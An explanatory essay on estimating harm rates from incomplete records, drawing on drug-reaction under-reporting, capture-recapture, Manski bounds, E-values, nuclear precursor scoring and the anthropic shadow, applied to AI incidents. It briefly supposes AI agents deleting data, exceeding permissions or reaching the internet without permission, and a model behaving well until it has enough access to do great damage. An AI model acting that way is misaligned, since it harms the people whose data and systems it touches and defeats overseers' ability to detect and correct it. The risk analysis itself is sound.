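Drug safety has the best-known figures. Doctors and other health workers report suspected side effects to national systems, mostly voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with the reactions found by intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, which implies a multiplier of about 17. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, and across that 16-point range the multiplier rises from about 6 to about 50.

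Later reviews still cite the 94% median, though not always correctly. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes under-reporting as "as high as 94%", but many studies found higher rates. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated a review of the causes of under-reporting, not its rate. Their earlier review found that under-reporting was strongly related to health workers' knowledge and attitudes, so a training campaign could change the reporting rate and make an old multiplier wrong. A more recent review, *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, still describes under-reporting across settings.

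The multiplier also varies by type of reaction and by place. The first five rows below are medians from Hazell and Shakir, and the last three come from individual studies cited in the hospital review.

| Reactions | Share reported | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 6% | 17 |
| All reactions, general practice | 5% | 20 |
| More serious reactions, general practice | 20% | 5 |
| More serious reactions, hospitals | 5% | 20 |
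| Specific serious reactions to specific drugs | 15% | 7 |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis (a life-threatening skin reaction), Canada | 4% | 25 |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 72% | 1.4 |
| Anaphylaxis, 80 patients | 48% | 2.1 |

Ten reports of serious reactions from general practice would imply about 50 cases at the reporting rate for serious reactions, but 200 at the rate for all reactions. Severity alone doesn't determine the multiplier, since the multipliers for the three kinds of dangerous reaction at the bottom of the table differ by a factor of 18. Similarly, in the police data, official records correctly classified 47% of the matched shootings but only 14% of the other deaths, so the multipliers would be about 2 and 7.

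Applying one of these numbers to AI would be a guess. Health workers know which drug a patient took and have an official place to report a reaction, whereas people harmed by AI may not know that AI was involved. Even for a single type of AI harm, the multiplier may change from year to year. In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two individual cases in AIID for 2024 and estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations, or 1.2 million per case. Applying that multiplier to the six cases of 2025 gives 7.2 million, well above their estimate of 4 million.

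A company can measure its own multiplier, the number of harmful conversations for each one reported. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month and users report 100 harmful ones. Reviewers read 20,000 conversations chosen at random and find 40 harmful ones, two of which users had reported. The reporting rate is 5%, so the 100 reports stand for about 2,000 harmful conversations. But because that rate is based on only two reported cases, its 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%, and the total could be from about 600 to 16,000.

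In this situation, scaling up the sample directly is better than using the multiplier. Forty harmful conversations in 20,000 also imply 2,000 in a million, with a much narrower interval of about 1,400 to 2,700. The multiplier is useful only for months when nobody took a sample, and only if users' reporting habits stay the same.

Rates of recorded incidents and rates estimated from samples must also use the same denominator. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions found in an active study per 10,000 doses used. For AI, the equivalent would be to compare reported incidents with incidents found by review, both per 10,000 conversations, for each product and level of severity.

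### Worst-case bounds

Without good lists or a good sample, an analyst can still work out what the missing data could change. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that are calculated by filling in every unknown outcome with the most favourable value possible, then with the least favourable. Because incident databases over-represent highly visible events, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes using these bounds to study whether greater automation makes harm more likely. It leaves the application to future research, but the calculation is simple.

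Suppose a hospital compares an old and a new AI tool for deciding which patients need urgent care. Each tool has handled 10,000 patients, but the hospital has lost track of some of those patients.

| | New tool | Old tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Outcome known | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmed, among those known | 90 | 240 |
| Harm rate among those known | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Lowest possible harm rate | 0.9% | 2.4% |
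| Highest possible harm rate | 10.9% | 22.4% |

Each tool's harm rate is lowest if none of its missing patients came to harm and highest if all of them did. The old tool's harm rate could be anywhere from 8.5 percentage points below the new tool's to 21.5 points above it, so the bounds don't establish which tool is safer. This range is 30 points wide, the sum of the shares of patients missing for the two tools, 10% and 20%. A larger hospital with the same shares missing would have a range just as wide.

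Better follow-up can show which tool has the lower harm rate without any assumption about the missing patients. If the hospital knew 9,900 outcomes for each tool, and the harm rates among those patients were still 1% for the new tool and 3% for the old one, the new tool's overall rate would be at most 2.0% and the old tool's at least 3.0%. This would not prove that the tools caused the difference, since the old one may have had sicker patients.

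The original data are also more informative than the worst case suggests. Even if none of the old tool's missing patients came to harm, the two tools would be equally harmful only if 150 of the new tool's 1,000 missing patients did. That is 15%, or 15 times the rate among the patients whose outcomes are known. A doctor who knows why patients drop out may be able to judge whether this is plausible. It probably isn't if most of them moved away, but it might be if many died elsewhere.

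Bounds also help when the recording probability is unknown. Systems A and B, introduced earlier, had 10 and 12 recorded harms from a million uses each. If each system's recording probability could be anything from 1% to 100%, A might be up to 83 times as harmful as B, or B up to 120 times as harmful as A. But suppose an audit shows that the probability is between 5% and 20% for A and between 40% and 80% for B. Ignoring chance variation in the counts, A then caused 50 to 200 harms and B caused 15 to 30. A is therefore more harmful by a factor of between 1.7 and 13, a range that includes the true factor of five. The raw counts ranked B as more harmful, so even rough knowledge of how each system's harms are recorded can correct a wrong ranking.

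Capture-recapture can also use bounds on the odds ratio between the lists instead of assuming independence. If lists of 200 and 500 incidents share 50, an odds ratio between 1 and 1.5 gives a total of 2,000 to 2,675. That range misses the true total of 4,000, which includes 2,000 incidents that could never reach either list and corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5. When Theodoro tried this approach on the agent logs, allowing odds ratios up to 1.5, the intervals contained the true number in 271 of 277 runs, compared with 250 under independence. However, Theodoro chose these limits after seeing the results, and a real analyst would have to justify them beforehand.

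### The E-value

The E-value, introduced by VanderWeele and Ding in 2017, measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away an association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the earlier example of chatbots with memory, harm seemed to be three times as likely in sessions with memory. The E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. This means a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were 5.4 times as common in sessions with memory and also made harm 5.4 times as likely. If one of these links is weaker, the other has to be stronger. A factor only four times as common in sessions with memory would have to make harm nine times as likely.

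In that example, session length was strong enough to explain the whole association between memory and harm. Long sessions were seven times as common with memory as without it, and harm was six times as likely in long sessions as in short ones. Memory itself made no difference, but an analyst who had not recorded session length might have been reassured by the E-value of 5.4. The E-value shows how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain an association, but judging whether such a factor exists requires knowing how people use the product.

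The odds ratio of 3 is also uncertain because of chance. Its 95% interval began at about 1.6, and the E-value for that lower limit is only 2.6. A hidden factor of that strength could make the data compatible with no effect.

Srivastava and Sah recommend the E-value alongside Manski's bounds in their discussion of selection bias in incident databases. However, the E-value formula applies to hidden common causes and can make a result look more robust to selective reporting than it is. A threefold difference in recording is enough to produce the observed ratio of 3. A hidden common cause and selective reporting can also produce that ratio together, and each can then be weaker than it would have to be alone.

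### Choosing a method or declining to estimate

An analyst who can randomly sample logs from the same system and period should estimate the harm rate directly from that sample. A multiplier is a reasonable substitute for nearby periods, provided the analyst calculates it separately for each severity level and has no reason to think reporting has changed.

Capture-recapture is worth trying if at least two lists come from different kinds of source, such as news reports and a regulator's complaints, rather than from two news databases. The lists also need a shared definition of an incident and a reliable way to match records between them. The analyst should describe the result as the number of incidents that could have reached a list, and give the total for several assumed degrees of dependence between the lists.

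Without a suitable sample or lists, the analyst should calculate bounds and check whether the decision is the same throughout the range. Mengesha and colleagues abstain when the range exceeds a factor of 100, which is a sensible limit for describing trends, but the width matters less for a decision. A hospital choosing between two tools can act on a thousandfold range if the same tool is better at every value, but not on a twofold range if the better tool changes partway through.

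If the decision does change within the range, and nobody can justify a narrower range, the analyst should decline to estimate. The analyst should instead report the number of confirmed incidents as a minimum, state how many unrecorded incidents it would take to reverse the decision, and name the data that would settle it. Current databases support no more than this for the worldwide total of AI incidents.

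## Using near misses as evidence

Some harms have happened only once or never, so analysts have almost no count to correct for under-reporting. They can still study near misses, but these are hard to interpret. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) observed in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* that when a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can deal with it.

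### Good news or bad news

An accident requires a dangerous situation and a failure of whatever should have contained it. A near miss is evidence about both. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that might try to delete important data. The yearly chance of an attempt is either 10% or 50%, the safeguard fails either 10% or 50% of the time, and the company considers all four combinations equally likely. If the safeguard fails, the data still has a 50% chance of surviving by luck, perhaps because somebody happens to have a recent copy. The estimated chance of losing the data in any year is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 4.5%.

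| Estimated chance of losing the data next year | Frequency of attempts uncertain | Frequency known to be 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| After an attempt that the safeguard stopped | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| After an attempt that only luck stopped | 9.4% | 6.5% |

In the middle column, one attempt raises the expected frequency of attempts from 30% to 43%. If the safeguard worked, its estimated failure rate falls only from 30% to 24%, so the estimated risk of harm still rises. A company that already knew how often attempts happen learns only about its safeguard, so the same near miss lowers its estimate of the risk. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a near miss is good news and both be reasoning correctly. If luck prevented the harm, the estimated risk rises for both of them, so anyone reporting a near miss should state what stopped the harm.

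### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures how close each near miss came to disaster through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A *precursor* is an event that could have led to reactor core damage if more things had gone wrong. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) traces the programme to a review committee that recommended analysing near misses this way in 1978. The programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

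The incident record is unusually complete. Plants must by law report failures of safety functions, the NRC keeps inspectors at every site, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Analysts discard most of these reports as minor. They assess the rest using a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures leading to core damage. In the model, they mark whatever failed in the real event as failed, give whatever worked its ordinary chance of failing, and allow for the chance that operators would have repaired the fault in time. They then calculate the probability of core damage.

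Suppose a plant loses its outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The second one does, so there is no accident. If the second generator fails 2% of the time, and operators would have failed to restore power in time in 10% of those cases, the score is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) separates events like this from dormant faults. If a generator was broken for a month but outside power never failed, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage during that month. With a 0.3% chance of losing power in the month, the fault's score would be about 0.003 × 0.02 × 0.1, or six in a million.

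An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least one in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and screening removed 141. Nine of the remaining events were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a fault for which the plant had filed no such report, so even these reports are incomplete.

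The NRC gives one of its highest scores, 0.4, to a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the seal around some cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and the staff cooled it with pumps intended for other purposes. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a corroded reactor lid, cracked nozzles, an emergency drain that debris might have blocked and pumps that might have failed. No emergency took place, but the combination scored 0.006.

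### From scores to expected accidents

In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) approximate the expected number of accidents by adding up the scores of all observed precursors. Dividing this sum by the years of reactor operation gives an accident rate. For AI, the sum could be divided by the number of test runs or conversations.

Suppose a system has had three near misses with scores of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.3. The expected number of accidents is 0.42. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that none became an accident was 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.7, or 62%. The system would therefore have had no accidents more often than not, despite these near misses.

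A second system, whose three near misses scored a tenth as much, had a 96% chance of avoiding an accident, compared with 62% for the first. The likelihood ratio is 0.62/0.96, or 0.64, so someone who began with even odds between the two systems, and learned only that there had been no accident, should still give the more dangerous one a probability of 39%. The near-miss scores differ tenfold, so they distinguish the systems far better than the absence of accidents does.

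Scores can also show improvement before there have been enough accidents to reveal it. Sattison reports that analysts found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, and estimated the rate of severe core damage at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. Using the same selection criteria for 1980 and 1981, they found 58 precursors and estimated the rate at 0.16 per 1,000. Precursors were no rarer than before, but they were less dangerous, partly because the reactors had gained extra protection after Three Mile Island.

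### Objections to adding up the scores

The NRC's own staff warn in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) that the sum can count the same risk twice. Suppose a plant has an accident only if it loses outside power while its backup generator is broken. If the chance of losing power is 10% each year and the generator is broken 2% of the time, the true rate is 0.002 accidents a year. Each power cut scores 0.02 because the generator might have been broken, which adds 0.002 a year on average. Each period with a broken generator also gets a score because the power might have failed, which adds nearly another 0.002, so the total is about twice the true rate.

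Other errors make the sum too low. The sum leaves out every event below the threshold, and in 2005 the NRC's models did not explicitly cover all fires, floods and other external hazards. Reyes found that about 26% of the precursors from 1993 to 2004 began or developed in ways that the plant's own risk study had not explicitly modelled. Wheatley and colleagues cite a similar figure of 30% for precursors from 2000 to 2010 that the NRC's models did not capture. Analysts can extend a model after such a surprise, but they cannot score a danger that is missing from the model and has not yet come to light through experience.

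Reyes reports that the yearly totals were the same order of magnitude as the core damage rates in the plants' risk studies and the NRC's models. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the NRC also used its models to calculate the scores. If a model underestimates how often two pumps fail together, both its core damage rate and the scores will be too low.

Wheatley and colleagues object that the NRC scored Three Mile Island, a near miss that became an accident, as 1. A relief valve stuck open there, but it might have closed. The scores for other events reflect what could have gone wrong, so for consistency this one should reflect the chance that the valve would close, and leaving that out makes the sum of the scores too high.

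For these reasons the NRC has used the scores mainly to follow relative trends, but Sattison advises against reading overall trends from the programme's reports because the selection criteria and models changed so often. Reyes found that a wider scope had added 23 precursors that analysts would not have examined under the 1997 to 1999 rules.

### Near misses that nobody recorded

The table below returns to the three near misses scored 0.1, 0.02 and 0.3 and changes one thing at a time.

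| Change | Expected accidents | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 62% |
| Ten unrecorded near misses scored 0.001 | 0.43 | 61% |
| One unrecorded near miss scored 0.5 | 0.92 | 31% |
| Correction for recording probability | 0.73 | 45% |
| Every score half as high | 0.21 | 80% |
| Every score twice as high | 0.84 | 31% |

The correction in the fourth row assumes that people record 90% of near misses like the one scored 0.3, 50% of those like the one scored 0.1 and 10% of those like the one scored 0.02. Dividing each score by its recording rate gives 0.3/0.9 + 0.1/0.5 + 0.02/0.1. This estimate is rough because there is only one event of each kind.

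Leaving out a few severe near misses affects a risk estimate much more than leaving out many minor ones. According to the NRC, two of the 74 American precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A record without half of the other 72 would have omitted less than a fifth of the total. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, can recover some missing near misses, but even many new reports improve the estimate only if they include the dangerous events.

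Some near misses are missing from the record because nobody has found them yet. In 2001, the two reactors at Point Beach in Wisconsin turned out to have a design flaw that could have disabled all their backup pumps for feeding water to the steam generators. It had been there for about 30 years. Reyes found that half of the dormant faults discovered between 1997 and 2004 had begun before 1997. When the NRC's staff counted each fault in every year it existed, long-lasting faults at four reactors accounted for 47% of the average risk from precursors over 12 years. Reyes says totals calculated this way cannot be used for trends, since later discoveries may change the figures for earlier years. Recent years tend to look safest, as they do in AI incident databases when entries are added late.

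### Hindsight in the score

The estimated chance that a near miss would have become an accident depends on which facts the analyst holds fixed. If the analyst holds every detail fixed, the chance is zero, because no accident happened. Suppose an engineer stops a runaway AI agent because she stayed late at work. She stays late only one evening in five, and nobody else is there on the other four. If the analyst treats her presence as given, the chance that the agent would have gone unnoticed may be 5%. If the analyst instead accounts for how often she stays late, the chance is 81%.

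The NRC settles most such choices in advance by keeping the failures fixed and letting the successes vary. A single score of 0.4 therefore means that an accident had a 40% chance of happening once those particular failures had occurred, not that the plant had a 40% chance of an accident that year.

Working backwards from an accident to its probability is riskier still. Srivastava and Sah propose an AI counterpart to the precursor score, which is the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation. They calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure by this score and by the size of the loss if harm occurs. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Assuming a score of 0.9 and a maximum loss of $500 million, they infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing, since 440/(0.9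 × 500) is 0.98.

That inference treats the loss that happened as the average over many deployments. Even if Knight Capital's deployments failed only once in a thousand times, a failure could still have cost $440 million. The firm's record of uneventful deployments would be much better evidence of how often its deployments failed. The estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the loss by 83% has the same problem, and it also depends on an assumed score of 0.15 with the oversight in place.

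### Why people learn the wrong lesson

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they judge them as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk people calculate. In one of their experiments, all participants received data on failures, but only one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option, even though they had been told the statistical risk.

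*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes a related experiment in which participants judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission went smoothly, in another a design flaw caused a problem but the sun's position happened to save the mission, and in the third the craft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission.

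A near miss can justify feeling somewhat safer when little was known about the risk beforehand. Suppose a manoeuvre has failed in three of ten attempts and then succeeds three times. Its failure rate drops from 30% to 23%, which can justify a real change of mind. If it had failed in 30 of 100 attempts, the same three successes would lower the rate only to 29% (30/103) and should hardly affect anyone's choice. In the spacecraft experiment, however, participants knew that luck had saved the mission. Needing luck to succeed is evidence of a flaw, and the manager deserved less credit for that mission than for an uneventful flight.

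March, Sproull and Tamuz suggest that organisations can learn from very few cases by examining each one in more detail and by imagining how it could have ended differently. Precursor scoring is a disciplined way of imagining those other endings. They also caution that people who study an event together may agree on a wrong explanation. For example, if an AI company decides that one careless contractor caused a near miss, it may stop looking for the flaw in its own monitoring.

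Other companies' experience can also mislead. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, shows that risky practices can look good because the organisations they ruined are no longer there to study. Suppose 100 companies test their AI products thoroughly and each earns $2 million. Another 100 skip the tests. Half of these earn $10 million, and the other half lose $10 million and close, so skipping the tests earns nothing on average. But somebody who surveys only the companies still in business will find that those that skipped the tests earn five times as much as those that ran them.

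A fairer comparison would follow every company from when it adopted its practice. Near misses make the bias worse, because the survivors include companies that skipped the tests and barely escaped, and whose managers may sincerely recommend doing the same.

### Do small failures predict large ones?

If common failures shared their causes with catastrophes, analysts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe by counting common failures. The best-known version of this idea comes from the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich, who proposed in 1931 that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often inferred that cutting minor accidents would cut major ones in proportion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele later criticised both the ratio and this inference, noting that Heinrich's original records are not available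 to check.

Inferring the risk of severe accidents from the rate of minor ones fails when the two have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The rate of slips and falls is little help in predicting whether a tank will overflow. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be more common when fewer accidents were recorded. Under-reporting of minor accidents could explain part of that result.

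Nuclear precursors don't follow a fixed ratio either. Adding up the yearly counts that Sattison gives for 1987 to 1997 produces the following totals.

| Score | Precursors |
|---|---|
| One in a million to one in 100,000 | 87 |
| One in 100,000 to one in 10,000 | 84 |
| One in 10,000 to one in 1,000 | 58 |
| One in 1,000 or higher | 3 |

The two lowest bands contain almost the same number of events, while the number falls by a factor of 19 at the last step. Screening probably removed some of the least serious events, and a different screening rule would produce a different ratio, which is another reason not to rely on a single ratio. Trends can also differ between bands. Reyes found that from 1993 to 2004, precursors in the lowest band became more frequent, while those between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 became less frequent. The rise in the lowest band came from the wider scope of the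 analysis and a large blackout in 2003.

Small failures can still give warning of a large one when they belong to the same chain of events. Wheatley and colleagues note that every major nuclear accident had forerunners. For example, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977, 18 months before one stuck open at Three Mile Island. The NRC scored the earlier event at 0.001. But forerunners are easiest to recognise afterwards. Relief valves also stuck open in at least six other events on the NRC's list of significant precursors, and none of those events damaged a core.

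Whether common AI failures predict catastrophic ones therefore depends on the mechanism. The example below uses made-up numbers for a company with two kinds of failure.

| | False answers | Agents exceeding their permissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in year 1 | 10,000 | 20 | 10,020 |
| Expected severe harms in year 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Failures in year 2 | 5,000 | 40 | 5,040 |
| Expected severe harms in year 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

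Total failures fall by half, but severe harms rise by 75%. The ratio of failures to severe harms is constant within each column, so counting each kind of failure separately correctly shows that severe harms are rising. This is close to Heinrich's original proposal, because his ratio was for accidents of the same kind. An agent that reaches the internet without permission, as OpenAI's did weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, is a better warning of a break-in than any number of wrong answers about history.

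Even separate counts cannot reveal a type of catastrophe that has no minor version. For example, if a model behaved well until it had enough access to do great damage, its earlier record would contain no related failures.

### Scoring an AI near miss

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received messages and a phone call from someone impersonating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller used what appeared to be an AI imitation of Vigna's voice and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive grew suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

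An analyst scoring this near miss using the NRC's method would take as given that the fake call reached the executive. Stopping the fraud then depended on the executive's doubts, the company's payment controls and the banks' ability to block or recover the money. The ranges below are guesses, because nobody knows how likely each of these was to work.

| What would have had to go wrong | Low guess | High guess |
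|---|---|---|
| An executive in this position believes the caller | 5% | 50% |
| The company's controls then let the payment through | 5% | 50% |
| The banks then fail to block or recover it | 30% | 90% |
| Score | 0.00075 | 0.225 |

The highest score is 300 times the lowest. Under the rule that Mengesha and colleagues apply to trends, a range this wide is a reason not to give a number.

Each probability has to apply to the cases that got past the earlier defences, as with the filters on the way into a database. A company's controls may stop 95% of ordinary fraudulent payments but far fewer of those that a trusted executive has personally approved. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. That case proves that all of a company's defences can fail together, but it can't be used to estimate how often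 this happens.

A company could measure one of the missing probabilities by making fake calls to its own staff. If 8 of 40 people believed the caller, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35%. Using that interval in the first row would narrow the range of scores from a factor of 300 to a factor of about 100. The company would learn more by testing its payment controls with requests from executives who had believed the fake call, because this would measure how the controls perform after the first defence has failed.

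## Deciding whether survival itself biases the evidence

Investigators can study near misses, but nobody would be left to study a catastrophe that killed everyone. The term *anthropic shadow* refers both to the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe for this reason and to the bias that some researchers believe this causes. If they are right, people who estimate the risk of extinction from their own history will underestimate it, however complete their records are. If they are wrong, correcting for the bias will exaggerate the risk, by a factor of 5.5 in the best-known example.

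### The case for the shadow

Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States in 2000, physicists studied whether its collisions could destroy the Earth. One imagined danger was *vacuum decay*, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. The physicists pointed out that cosmic rays cause comparable collisions all the time, so nature would almost certainly start such a disaster before the collider did. That is reassuring only if such natural disasters are rare, as the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years seems to show.

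Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that Earth's long survival doesn't show that such catastrophes are rare, because observers can live only in places that have escaped destruction. If vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, a few planets might still last for billions of years, and everyone with a long history would live on one of them. On this view, Earth's age can't rule out even a rate that high.

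Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the argument to disasters that people might survive, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Call the chance of an eruption in some long period P, and the chance that humanity survives an eruption Q. In their example P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and observers would survive on 50 of those. Another 500 planets would have no eruption. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50 have an eruption in their past:

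PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The true chance of an eruption is 1/2, 5.5 times the frequency that survivors find on average. This factor grows as the event becomes deadlier, without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

The comparison with survivorship bias is natural because the surviving planets, like the bombers that Wald studied, are a filtered sample. Ćirković and colleagues give impact craters as a possible example. Geologists know of no very large crater from the recent past, but nobody would be alive to look for one if an asteroid 100 km across had hit the Earth in the last million years.

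Even those who argue that survival biases the evidence limit the claim to certain hazards. The hazard must have been able to destroy humanity or its ancestors, its frequency must be uncertain, and the estimate must rest mainly on records from Earth. A collision with a black hole, for example, does not meet the last condition, because astronomers can estimate its chance from the stars near the Sun, which would be there whether or not anyone on Earth had survived.

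Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence of this independent kind. No planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. These facts can't show that vacuum decay is rare, because it would destroy its observers at the moment they could first see it. For vacuum decay, they instead used the Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded with 95% confidence that it happens in any given region at most once every 2.5 billion years on average.

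*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this calculation works only for catastrophes that prevent planets from forming as effectively as they destroy existing ones. Hostile robots that colonise space, another danger on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, would be unlikely to stay in a region until new planets formed. The objection is sound for most of the list but weaker for vacuum decay, which would stop new planets from forming in the region it destroyed.

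### Two effects that cancel

Thomas accepts the figure of 1/11 but denies that survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5. The figure describes the history that survivors should expect if they already know the chance of an eruption. Real survivors instead know their history and want to estimate that chance.

Thomas approaches the question through a series of cases. In the first, Jacob flips an ordinary coin many times to estimate its chance of landing heads. The observed share of heads is a good estimate, and it gets better with more flips.

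Next, Jacob has a dog that gets excited by portraits. Each time the coin lands heads, the dog barks with a known probability of 1 − q. This time it never barks. Silence is more likely when there are few heads, so Jacob might suspect that he has seen unusually few. But he has counted the heads. If there were k of them, the chance of silence was qᵏ, whatever the coin's bias p:

Pr(k heads and no bark | p) = Pr(k heads | p) × qᵏ

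The last factor doesn't contain p, so it can't affect the comparison between values of p. Jacob should draw the same conclusion as he would if there were no dog. An eruption corresponds to heads, and an eruption that ends all life corresponds to a bark.

For people who have survived 11 periods with one eruption, again with Q = 0.1, the calculation below compares the "corrected" eruption chance of 1/2 with the observed frequency of 1/11.

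| | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| One head in 11 flips of a coin | 0.54% | 39% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among survivors, a history with one eruption is evidence for the higher chance. But survival itself is much stronger evidence for the lower chance, because so few planets would survive 11 periods at the higher one. Multiplying the two ratios gives exactly the same evidence as a coin would. Thomas compares the mistake of using only the second row to judging a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

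A formula in *Anthropic Shadow* supports the same conclusion. For N possible disasters, each with a chance α of happening and a chance β of being lethal if it happens, the probability that k of them happened and people survived is proportional to αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ(1 − β)ᵏ. Whatever β is, this probability is highest when α equals the observed frequency, k/N. Ćirković and colleagues also treat survival as evidence when they remark that very high values of β become less plausible as k rises, because people could hardly have survived so many extremely deadly events.

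When Q is zero, survivors will always find no eruptions in their past. The true rate can't be below zero, so the observed frequency will probably be an underestimate. Thomas notes that if a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, the observed frequency of heads is probably an underestimate too. By the rule of three, the chance of heads could still be as high as about 0.3%, but the flips are evidence that heads is unlikely.

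### Jack, Jill and the fishing net

The coin differs from an eruption in that Jacob would have been alive to hear the dog bark. Thomas therefore introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth and learns how many eruptions it has had and that none was fatal. Her existence doesn't depend on what happened there, so she can estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way.

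Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if an eruption had been fatal. But he and Jill can know all the same facts about both planets, including that Jack and Jill exist. The only important difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Given the facts they share, neither statement is more probable under one eruption rate than another, so if Jill should trust the observed frequency, Jack should too.

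The argument is weaker at an earlier step, the move from Jacob to Jill. Unlike a barking dog, fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, and on some theories of self-location this difference matters. For example, if somebody knows that the world contains either 10 people or 100, but not which person they are, learning "I am Jacob" favours the smaller world by ten to one, because each person is a tenth of that world but only a hundredth of the other. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule that anyone who knows a coin has a chance p of landing heads should expect heads with probability p, even if the result will affect how many people live. He acknowledges that this is one of the points most open to dispute.

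Proponents of the anthropic shadow often compare survivors to someone who fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide. She catches only large fish, but this isn't evidence about whether there are small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on how she came to have the net. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so being unable to get different evidence doesn't settle what her evidence shows.

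### How long humanity has lasted

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply similar reasoning to real data in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of about one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider a higher natural rate almost impossible, and a rate above one in 87,000 unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second limit to one in 870,000.

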